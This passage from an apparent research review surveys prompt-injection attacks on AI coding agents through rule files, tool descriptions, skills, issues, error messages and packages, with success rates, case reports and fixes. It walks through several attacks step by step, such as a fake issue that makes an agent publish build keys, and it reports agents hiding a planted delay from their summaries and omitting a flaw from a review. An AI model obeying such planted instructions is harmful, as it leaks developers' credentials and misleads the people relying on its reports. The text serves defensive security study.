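| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
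| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Both models resisted the attack better in Copilot than in Cursor, so the tool around the model affected how well the attack worked. The products and models tested date from 2025, and all now have successors.

The next table gives the results by type of goal, averaged over the five projects, with Cursor's automatic model selection. Some instructions count towards more than one goal.

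| Goal | Instructions | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into a system) | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery (learning about the machine) | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact (damaging or disrupting it) | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control (contacting the attacker's server) | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) | 38 | 71.5% |
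| Credential access (finding passwords and keys) | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion (avoiding detection) | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence (keeping access) | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 9 | 55.6% |

Discovery may score highly because its commands, such as listing the machine's settings, resemble ordinary development work. The highest rate comes from only three instructions, and the lowest from only nine.

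The definition of success was generous. A test counted as a success if the agent's command matched at least a fifth of the expected one, or if it matched any part that went beyond routine setup. When two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 tests by hand, their results matched the program's 99.1% of the time, but they found only 89.6% of the attacks counted as successful had fully carried out the intended action. If that share holds for the highest success rate, 84%, the agent fully carried out the intended action in about 75% of those tests.

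Agents also adapted their commands. When a planted instruction asked for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk and then narrowed it to users' home folders. Liu and colleagues later pointed out that an attacker therefore doesn't need a script written for a particular machine.

### How much the wording mattered

In a smaller test, the researchers used 20 planted instructions that told the agent to collect data, and varied the text. Changing the developer's request had little effect, and 15 to 19 of the attacks worked each time. The agent read the poisoned rule file even when the request did not mention it.

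The attack's success depended heavily on how the rule file presented the instruction. When a heading made it a required first step, 17 of 20 attacks worked. None worked when the file said only that the instruction was for debugging, and one worked with almost no framing. The agent was therefore much more likely to run a command when the text presented it as part of the job than when a file merely mentioned it.

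In all the main tests, the agent could run commands without asking. To see whether an attack needs this permission, Liu and colleagues changed the instruction so that the agent would write the command into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the resulting file contained code that matched the attack. A developer who ran the program without reading it would also run the attacker's command, but the test did not measure how many developers would do that.

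### PackHallu: swapping one package for another

The package hallucination attack by Wang and colleagues, published in October 2026, has the narrower goal of making the agent import the attacker's package in place of a real one while still completing the developer's task. Their method, PackHallu, uses a language model to rewrite the planted text repeatedly and keeps the versions that work best on a practice agent. The attacker needs no access to the victim's agent.

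The tests covered 8 agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Cursor, and 13 models. The main test used the open-source framework OpenHands with five open models. Its tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that require real packages. For each package, the researchers built a substitute that worked the same way but also printed a message when a program used it. They put the substitutes on a private copy of PyPI and turned off the agents' confirmation prompts.

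The experiments used two measures of success. The import rate is the share of tasks where the poisoned rule file makes the agent import the attacker's package, out of those where the agent imports the real package when the file is clean. The run rate is the share of tasks where the altered code runs and triggers the attacker's package, out of those where the clean version of the code also runs. The difference matters because an import has no effect until someone runs the program.

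| Model | Import rate | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 68.5% | 63.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash 30B | 84.0% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| Average | 79.29% | 67.68% |

The gap is widest for the smallest model, which often wrote the import but did not produce a working program that used the package.

A generic attack, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions and swap the package, reached 14.99% for imports and 11.35% for code that also ran. Comparing PackHallu with this attack exaggerates PackHallu's advantage, because the generic text was not adapted to the agent. TAP, an older automated method that also revises its text after each attempt, averaged about 45% and 34% on the same tasks. PackHallu's import rate was about 34 points higher than that of TAP, its strongest rival, and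 about 64 points higher than that of the generic attack.

### An instruction that makes up 1% of the input

Everything else in the agent's context dilutes a planted instruction. In one example from OpenHands, the planted text accounted for 139 of the 13,826 input tokens, or 1%. The rest of the rule file took up 2.4%. Tool descriptions took up 32% and a catalogue of available skills 29%, so most of the dilution came from the agent's own material.

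Wang and colleagues examined how this affects attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other tokens in its context when it processes each token. They added up the attention that Qwen3-Coder-30B gave to the planted text in tasks using the charting package Seaborn. PackHallu's text received 0.68% of the total and had an import rate of 97.5%. The texts from five other methods received 0.24–0.33% and had import rates of 0–55%.

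Attention does not explain the whole difference. TAP's text received 0.32% of the attention and worked 55% of the time, while text from another method, ObliInjection, received 0.33% and never worked. Wang and colleagues point out that TAP writes a coherent instruction, whereas ObliInjection produces mostly meaningless strings. The analysis covers one model and one package, and it shows only a correlation, because nobody changed the attention directly to see whether the agent's behaviour changed too.

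The attack was much weaker on 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project, with an import rate of 18.6% and a run rate of 16.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra code, which leaves the planted text a smaller share of the context. But these tasks also involved different packages, and the project code already imported the real ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of context length.

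The text's position within the rule file had a modest effect on imports. In a test with another framework, OpenCode, the average import rate was 82.6% with the text at the beginning, 74.0% in the middle and 77.3% at the end. The run rates were almost equal, at 49.0%, 46.5% and 48.9%.

### From the practice agent to other agents

Wang and colleagues also tested text prepared on OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B against other agents. With the same model in five other frameworks, the average import rate was above 70%, but individual results ranged from 16% to 98%. With GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the rate was 97.9% for the data package pandas and 38.6% for the numerical package NumPy.

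The text also worked when both the framework and the model were different. The import rate was 69–98% in Cursor, depending on the package and model, and 31–59% in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The NumPy results may be unreliable, because the paper gives both 81.8% and 24.7% for what appears to be the same framework and model.

In OpenHands, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models follow rule files more faithfully, including the planted instructions.

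In 27 of 87 NumPy tasks, Claude Code's final code included the attacker's package. In 22 of these, the agent cited the planted rule as a requirement. In three, it identified the text as an attack in its reasoning but complied anyway.

In 33 of the 60 failures, the agent wrote the import, but the program crashed because the package was not installed, and the agent went back to the real NumPy. It refused out of suspicion in 16 cases and silently ignored the instruction in the other 11. If the package had been installed, the attack could have succeeded in as many as 60 of the 87 tasks.

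### Tool descriptions

A rule file belongs to one project, but the description of a connected tool can enter the context for every request. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote tool descriptions intended to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, whatever the user asked. The user does not have to request the malicious tool, because the agent runs the command with its own built-in terminal tool.

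The experiments used imitations of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae, built from leaked system prompts and tool definitions, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. Each agent was tested on 100 cases, made up of ten commands with ten user requests each. After tuning on eight requests, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a handwritten description.

On the real products, the same attack averaged 50%, and the handwritten description only 2%. The imitations had made both attacks look stronger than they were. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the products' protections and other differences from the imitations.

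The attack depended heavily on knowledge of the agent's internal prompt. Without that prompt, the success rate of a version refined on only two requests fell from 70% to 20%, but using a similar prompt found online restored it to 71%. The descriptions prepared for Claude Sonnet 4 worked much less often on imitations of the agent that used other models, averaging 26% success across GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

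Products also differ in how they handle poisoned descriptions. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven programs that connect to MCP servers. They found that Claude Desktop had strong protections and that Cursor was highly susceptible.

### Skills

An attacker can keep harmful code out of the text that the model reads first by putting it in a skill's script. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) put malicious code in a helper script and rewrote the skill's main file so that running the script looked like a normal first step. They tested this on 100 skills from a public sharing site, each with a task that would normally call for it.

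The agents never carried out malicious commands written openly in the main file. The disguised version made Claude Code run the script in 80.7% of tests on average across four models, ranging from 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% with GLM-4.7. On a smaller set of 30 skills, the rate was 28.7% with GPT-5.4, 29.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the script ran, even if a sandbox would have prevented the damage. They also let the attacker revise each skill after a failure, using feedback from the agent under attack. When skills prepared on GLM-4.7 were used unchanged on other models, success fell from 83.8% to 49.8% with GPT-5-mini and from 47.0% to 35.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower figures are a better estimate of success for an attacker who publishes a skill without knowing who will install it.

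### Issues

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested malicious issues on coding agents. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the products tested were Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, and the places that carried the attacks included comments, PDFs, websites, source files and the hidden data attached to images.

Vaughan (2026) reports that 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard in 4,176 runs. The rate for Codex Desktop was 79.2%. In a second article on the benchmark, Vaughan explains that every blocked attack was stopped by the model's own refusal, never by a protection in the surrounding agent.

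The test was less varied than the number of runs suggests. Vaughan notes that the researchers generated 696 variants from six original issues in two Python projects. The total works out at six runs per variant, so many of the runs share most of their content, and the average reflects those six issues more than malicious issues in general.

### Output that arrives while a task runs

An agent repairing a program has to read error messages, which may come from a service that someone else controls. In *CARI*, published in October 2026, the attacker controls an application's backend (the server side). The victim's agent works on another part of the application and has to find out why a test against that backend fails. The backend's error message includes instructions that appear to explain how to fix the problem.

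In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small to-do application in four programming languages and chose ten goals for the attacker. They tested five models, running 15 trials of each combination of language, goal and model. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). They defined success strictly. For example, stealing a key counted only if the agent sent the exact test key to the attacker's server.

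These trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research framework. Attacks succeeded less often against commercial products. In the Python project, the success rate with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when the researchers switched to Codex, and the rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.0% to 58.7% when they switched to Claude Code.

The averages combine very different results for different requests. Both products always carried out requests to send the machine's network address and to delete the agent's own history, but never carried out requests to change file permissions or add the attacker's login key. When Fu and colleagues replaced the explicit commands in the two unsuccessful requests with more general descriptions of the same actions, success rose to 33–47%, so the earlier failures had depended more on the wording than on the action. Even with the original wording, zero successes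 in 15 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level.

One of the ten goals was to waste computing resources. The error message contained an instruction to keep retrying until the agent had made 100 attempts. Successful attacks used between 491 and 4,755 times as many tokens as the normal task, and up to 45 million tokens in a single run. The research framework did not limit the number of steps, so a product with a limit would stop earlier.

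In another test, the attacked agent wrote the malicious instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran that file, followed the instruction and created another test file with the same instruction. The chain reached its planned length of five agents with all three models tested. The attack aimed to make each agent send a network address, a request agents almost never refused, so the result does not show that more suspicious requests would spread as easily.

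### The entry points side by side

| Entry point | Study | What the attacker needs | Agents and models | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule file | Liu and colleagues | A developer who imports the file | Cursor and Copilot with 2025 models | Run a command of a chosen kind | 41–84% |
| Rule file | Wang and colleagues | The same, plus a published package | OpenHands with five open models | Import the attacker's package, and run it | 79% imported, 68% ran |
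| Tool description | Xie and colleagues | A developer who connects the tool, and some knowledge of the agent's prompt | Five products, and imitations with Claude Sonnet 4 | Run a chosen command on any request | 87% on imitations, 50% on products |
| Skill | Jia and colleagues | A user who installs the skill | Claude Code with four models, then six newer ones | Run a hidden script | 81% on average, 29% with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
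| Issue | Singh and colleagues | An account, and an agent that works on the issue | Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code | Several kinds of malicious action | 66.5% |
| Output during a task | Fu and colleagues | Control of a service that the agent has to use | mini-swe-agent with five models, Codex and Claude Code | Ten goals, from data theft to wasted computing | 95% in the research framework, 59–61% on products |

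The studies used different models, goals and definitions of success, so their results cannot be used to rank the entry points by danger. The entry points also require different levels of access, since a stranger can file an issue, while an attacker who controls a company's backend is already well placed to do harm.

The attacker's goal may explain why closely related models seem resistant in one study and vulnerable in another. GPT-5.4 ran the hidden script in fewer than a third of the skill tests, but GPT-5.5 imported the attacker's package in about three-quarters of the PackHallu tests. Changing a package's name looks like a normal coding convention, while running an unfamiliar script looks suspicious. No study has yet tested both attacks on the same model under the same conditions.

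### What the experiments establish about cause

The experiments give strong evidence that planted text causes the harmful actions. Wang and colleagues counted only tasks where the same agent used the real package when the rule file was clean, so the agent is very unlikely to have switched to the attacker's invented name by chance. In the AIShellJack test, changing only the framing of an instruction reduced the number of successes from 17 in 20 to none.

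Fu and colleagues provide the best evidence that where an instruction appears also matters. They put identical text in three places and told the agent to look there each time, so the text always reached the model. The attacks' goals were to collect account information, steal a key and change file permissions. The table gives the success rates over 45 trials for each model and place.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
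|---|---|---|
| A document about debugging | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| The error message returned to the agent | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Ye and colleagues found that an instruction works better when its style resembles the user's. Here the style stayed the same and the success rate still changed by more than 80 percentage points, so style cannot be the only cause.

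The comparison may favor error messages, though, because the texts that Fu and colleagues published for these goals are written as messages from a testing program. They fit naturally in an error message but look odd in a document. An instruction written to suit a document might do better there, as the high success rates for rule files suggest. The experiment shows that the same text can succeed or fail depending on where it appears, but not that error messages are always the most dangerous place.

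### What happens before and after the measured step

Most of these experiments start with the attacker's text already where the agent can read it. In practice, a developer first has to import the rule file, install the skill or connect the tool. The experiments measure how often the attack works after that step, but not how often developers take it. If one in 1,000 developers imported a poisoned file and the attack then worked 80% of the time, it would affect 8 developers in 10,000.

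The PackHallu tests used a private registry, which leaves out more steps of a real attack. A real attacker would have to publish the package on a public registry, give it a believable name and keep it online until a victim's agent installed it. The registry's staff or a security company might remove it first. The substitute packages in the tests also worked exactly like the originals, which would take effort for a large package.

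Automatic approval removes the person who might have stopped the attack. Testing agents this way is less artificial than it was in 2025, because Claude Code now uses auto mode by default and rarely asks for permission. But Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code with a setting that skips permission checks, so their result doesn't show how often auto mode's classifier would have stopped the installation. Fu and colleagues used the default settings of Codex and Claude Code, which allowed the attacker's actions without human approval, so their product results are closer to normal use.

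The choice of tasks can also raise the success rate. In AIShellJack's main tests, the agent was always asked to follow the poisoned rules. In CARI, the agent could not investigate the failing test without reading the attacker's message. In many ordinary development tasks, the agent would never open the poisoned text, or would read it among hundreds of other files. The benchmark in *Trojan Horse* (2026) is closer to ordinary work because its tasks come from the real issues and commit history of open-source projects, and none of its requests mention the planted text.

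## Case reports: attacks shown on released products and found on users' machines

Case reports describe attacks on products that people use, with the access those products have in practice. In a few cases, someone found the planted text on a user's machine.

A successful demonstration proves that a stranger's text could trigger a harmful action in one version and configuration of a product. It doesn't show how often the attack works, how many users have that configuration or whether criminals use it. Many of those who report these attacks, including Aikido, Invariant Labs, Tenet Security and Forever Security, also sell protection against them. That gives them good reason to look hard for real flaws, but also to describe those flaws as widespread. Their estimates of scale therefore deserve more doubt than their demonstrations, which the product's vendor can usually check.

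### PromptPwnd: an issue that published a project's keys

Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, reported an attack in December 2025 on the GitHub project for Gemini CLI, Google's own coding agent. The project used a Gemini model to sort new issues, and the job inserted each issue's title and body into the model's prompt. The attack worked as follows:

1. An outsider files an issue that begins with a complaint about a login button.
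2. The rest of the issue imitates an extra section of GEMINI.md, the rule file that Gemini CLI loads as guidance. It tells the agent to edit the issue and put the job's keys in the text.
3. The agent makes the edit, which the job permits because sorting issues involves editing them.
4. The keys appear in a public issue, where the outsider can copy them.

The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. The agent could use only four commands, one for printing text and three for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but these were enough to leak the keys.

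The job stored the issue's text in environment variables to keep the shell from running it as a command. This did not prevent prompt injection, because the model still received the text.

Daelman, who works for Aikido, tested the attack on a private copy of the project with test credentials. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido calls the test the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a build pipeline. The vulnerable configuration was real, but the test involved no criminal and no working key. Daelman reports that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, which he does not name. He says that only some of the vulnerable workflows are confirmed to be exploitable.

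The GitHub actions for Claude Code and Codex had safer defaults. They normally run only when someone with write access triggers them, but each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger Claude Code with that setting on could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. The attack worked even if the job did not insert the attacker's text into the prompt, because the agent fetched the text with its own tools. Codex was vulnerable only if the maintainer had also weakened a second setting.

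### Comment and Control: three bounties and no advisories

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed similar attacks on three products under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with assisting. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how Guan misled each agent:

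- **Claude Code Security Review** checks proposed changes for flaws. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request. The agent ran the commands and included the output in its review, so the credentials appeared in a comment on the pull request.
- **Gemini CLI Action** responds to issues. Guan added a forged section of "trusted" content after the ordinary text of an issue, and the agent posted its own API key as a comment.
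- **GitHub's Copilot agent** works on issues that a developer assigns to it. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment, and the agent followed them once a developer had assigned the issue.

Anthropic received the report in October 2025. It raised the report's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid Guan $100 in November and updated the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot attack as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid $1,337, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

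According to the same article, GitHub by default does not give a project's secrets to a job started by an outsider's pull request from a fork (a separate copy of the project). A stranger could steal stored keys through a pull request only if the maintainers had chosen a more permissive trigger.

The Next Web reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Vulnerability scanners rely on these entries, so a team that still runs an old version may never get a warning. GitHub now removes HTML comments, so attackers can no longer hide instructions there as Guan did against the Copilot agent, but they can still write visible ones.

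### GitInject: a rule file inside the change under review

Demonstrations like these usually report one success each, but in *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They created temporary GitHub projects, ran real review and triage jobs on them, and checked the results. Each provider's agent failed against at least one serious attack. Of 23 combinations of attack and job, 15 succeeded against at least one model.

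The most serious attacks put a rule file in the proposed change. The review job copies the changed version of the project onto a server. If an outsider has added a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file, the agent loads it before the review begins and treats it as guidance from the project's owner, although no maintainer has accepted it.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded with each model, leaving out an attack that only wastes money.

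| Model | Instructions in a pull request or issue | Instructions in a rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

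An instruction to recover the job's Gemini key failed in every run when it was in a pull request's description. The same instruction succeeded in every run, with all three Gemini models, when it was in the rule file, GEMINI.md.

The second rule-file attack targeted the agent's judgement. The researchers proposed a security module with a flaw that lets an attacker work out a secret token from small differences in response time. In a rule file, they told the reviewing agent that a separate team handled such code. The two older Claude models then left the flaw out of their reviews, although Claude reported it when there was no rule file. Limiting the agent's tools can't prevent this attack, because the agent doesn't need tools to leave a flaw out of its review.

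Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both rule-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, complied with both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. The researchers ran each attack five times with each model, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. The results did not depend on exact wording, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten rewordings of each attack succeeded when placed in the rule file and failed when placed in the pull request.

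Whether an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the platform. A model had suggested planting instructions in an error log so that Claude would move a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. It failed from an outsider's account because when a change comes from a fork, GitHub withholds information that the job needs, so the job never started.

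Simulated tests leave out such details. The researchers compared 69 attack routes, of which 14 worked on the live system. A version of the AgentDojo test environment predicted only four of those 14, and two other simulators predicted none.

For the Gemini tests, the researchers changed the job's trigger to one that makes secrets available when an outsider proposes a change. Google documents this option with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key therefore applies only to projects that use the same trigger.

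Isbarov and colleagues also tested fixes against nine of the attacks and checked whether the agents could still do five ordinary review tasks. A one-line change that stops the job from saving its GitHub token to disk blocked three attacks without breaking any of the ordinary tasks. Also limiting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files left only two attacks working, but one ordinary task failed. Refusing automatic review to outsiders stopped those two attacks but made another ordinary task fail. One of the two was the attack that wastes money, in which a very long pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 even when it refused.

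In September 2026, a search of GitHub returned about 30,300 job files that refer to Claude Code's action, 2,200 to Codex's and 1,600 to Gemini CLI's. The search did not measure how many of these jobs accept strangers' contributions without approval. The researchers told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the attacks and published them after an agreed waiting period, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

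### The GitHub MCP leak: private data in a public pull request

An agent on a developer's computer can leak data in a similar way if it has access to both public and private projects. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this in May with Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus and connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration account had one public project (a Pacman game) and several private ones.

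The attacker filed an issue on the public project, complaining that the author deserved more recognition and asking for a chapter about the author based on the introductory pages of all the author's projects. The account's owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues. The agent read the private projects and put what it found, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, in a proposed change to the public project, where anyone could read it.

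The issue described a plausible improvement to the project, and the agent treated it as part of the job. The attack worked without hidden text or a forged role marker. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the harm to a "lethal trifecta" that the MCP server gave the agent: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reports that developers can avoid the attack if they check the agent's actions carefully. However, Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, though it gives no figure.

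Invariant Labs does not consider this a bug in GitHub's code, and argues that GitHub can't fix it through changes to its servers alone. Each tool worked as intended, and the harm came from the order in which the agent used them. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one project per session and sells software that can enforce this limit.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) gave the MCP server a scanner that looks for passwords and keys in data moving to or from public projects. This blocks a common way of stealing credentials, but it would probably not have stopped the demonstrated leak, because salaries and travel plans are not credentials.

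*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar problem on Microsoft's platform for hosting and building code. Hidden instructions in a pull request can lead a developer's agent to sensitive data that the developer has permission to see. As in the GitHub case, the agent acts as a confused deputy for the pull request's author, who may not have that permission.

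### Agentjacking: a fake error with a helpful fix

Developers expect an error report to explain what went wrong, and often how to fix it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this expectation through Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and submit a fake error.

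Muncaster (2026) describes the steps in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The attacker formats the error so that part of it looks exactly like Sentry's own advice when Sentry's MCP server passes it to an agent. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent follows the advice and installs the attacker's package, which runs with the developer's permissions and can steal cloud keys and access tokens.

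Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a valid public key that accepts fake errors. An attack also requires a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to fix the errors, so fewer organisations are probably at real risk.

Muncaster and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* give a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast gives the same figure for Claude Code alone. Tenet describes its tests as controlled but also reports that agents acted on its errors at real organisations, including Fortune 500 companies. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack* describes several of these companies as compromised, but Tenet maintains that it breached nothing. It is unclear whether criminals have used the method.

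Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June 2026. Forkast reports that by 12 June Sentry had added a filter for one particular string but declined to address the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry's position has some basis, because the public key exists so that unknown browsers can send reports, and a forged error can be identical to a genuine one. Agents ran the attacker's code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

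### A repository without malicious code

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, split an attack into parts that look harmless separately. SecurityWeek identifies them as members of Mozilla's 0DIN security team. They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running, and the following happened:

1. The agent read the setup notes and installed the required packages.
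2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error and named a setup command to run first.
3. The agent ran that command, as it would for an ordinary setup error.
4. The command started a script that looked up a "setting" in DNS, the internet's directory of names, which can also store short texts.
5. The setting was a command, and the script ran it. This gave the attacker remote control with the developer's permissions.

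A scan of the project finds no malicious code, because the harmful command is in the DNS entry. The attacker can also change the command at any time without touching the project. A careful reviewer could still notice that the script runs whatever text it receives.

This attack depends less on the model than the others do. A person following the same setup notes by hand would run the same script, so the attack could work without any AI tool. With an agent, the developer does not have to see the error or decide whether to trust the suggested fix. Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration and give no success rate or response from Anthropic.

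The Hacker News (2026) describes a related attack from July 2026 that does not require an error. A project's README recommended running a security checker before proposing a change. When a user asked for security testing, the agent ran the checker, which started the attacker's program. According to the report, Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, but none covers advice in an ordinary README. Claude Code warns users when they open a project with a suspicious configuration file, but it did not warn about the README.

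### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported an attack it had found on a customer's computer. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net, 2026) summarises the findings. The Downloads folder contained a roughly 13-kilobyte AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to an MCP server of the attacker's choice and install a malicious npm package.

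The researchers did not know who wrote the file or how it had reached the folder. They point out that a website can place a file in a Downloads folder without a click or permission from the user. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. The attack therefore relies on both the model's tendency to follow rule files and a weak assumption about who can write to a trusted folder.

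In April 2026, NVIDIA had demonstrated another way to plant such a file. A malicious code library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md. The file instructed the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and not to mention the delay in its summaries.

Forever's product stopped the npm package before installation, which suggests that Codex had begun to follow the file. The researchers then reproduced the whole attack in an isolated environment, where Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator.

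The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, though nobody had found one targeting it on a customer's machine. In about half the tests, Claude Code changed its settings and connected to the researchers' server, which exposed the user's login token.

This case counts as observed in use, but there is only one known target, and the only evidence comes from the company whose product stopped the attack. npm has removed the package. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow rule files in trusted folders. Neither company had responded publicly by 2 November.

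### Incidents with victims

Confirmed harm to real users is much rarer than successful demonstrations. In one of the strongest cases, Cline's developers reported an unauthorised release of its command-line tool on npm on 17 February 2026. Isbarov and colleagues cite the case as an example of a chain in which prompt injection leads to cache poisoning (planting files that later build jobs reuse) and then to stolen credentials. Such an attack on one project's build system can reach people who never used the misled agent. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic has also acknowledged that attackers exploited some variants of the Claude Code workflow flaw before it was disclosed.

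CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (2026), a victim's own account, describes a malicious npm package that used prompt injection to take over the team's coding agent and spread harmful code to at least eight projects. CodingEagles links the package to PolinRider, a campaign associated with North Korea. The attackers also used an ordinary script to hide their activity, so conventional malware may have done some of the spreading. No one has independently confirmed how much the agent contributed.

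Tenable analysed a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) from another campaign. Once on a developer's machine, the worm writes instructions for AI assistants to run a command without mentioning it to the user. For Cursor, it creates a rule file that applies to every conversation and every file. These instructions could help the attacker keep access after the developer has removed the worm.

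The same campaign targeted the AI tools that analyse malware. Tenable found malicious code inside a package on PyPI, wrapped in a comment full of requests about weapons of mass destruction. The attackers probably hoped that a model would refuse to process the file and so not report the code. The worm and the comment show that real attackers now write text for models to read, but not how often this worked.

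### Compromised tools that misled no model

Other incidents involve AI coding tools but do not exploit how a model reads text. In the largest recent case, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Cursor estimated that this affected at most 5,000 users, according to anoni.net. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so developers were exposed even if they never typed a request.

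The code sent the attacker details about the computer and tried to set up remote access, which failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company's systems had not been breached. By 2 November, neither company had explained how the attacker was able to publish under Anthropic's verified account. Installing a newer version does not remove the settings the malware left behind.

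TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports a similar deception, in which an npm package that posed as an interface for Codex was harmless at first but later began to steal users' login tokens. Google Cloud describes an attack that uses a project configuration file. When a developer opens the project folder, the editor reads the file, which makes the machine download and run the attacker's code. Google has linked the file to a known group of attackers. The attack doesn't depend on a model's response because the editor processes the file directly.

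In September 2026, Air Security published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents installed plugins. Plugin marketplaces approve one exact version of a plugin's code and identify it by a 40-character string. The agents requested that version but never checked what they received (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could give a branch, a separate line of the code, the same name as the string. Git, the program that fetches the code, would then deliver the branch, and the agent would report that it had installed the approved version.

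The remedy is to compare the downloaded code with the approved version and stop if they differ. Unlike a filter for planted instructions, this check works whatever the attacker writes. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product.

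## A census of hidden instructions on GitHub

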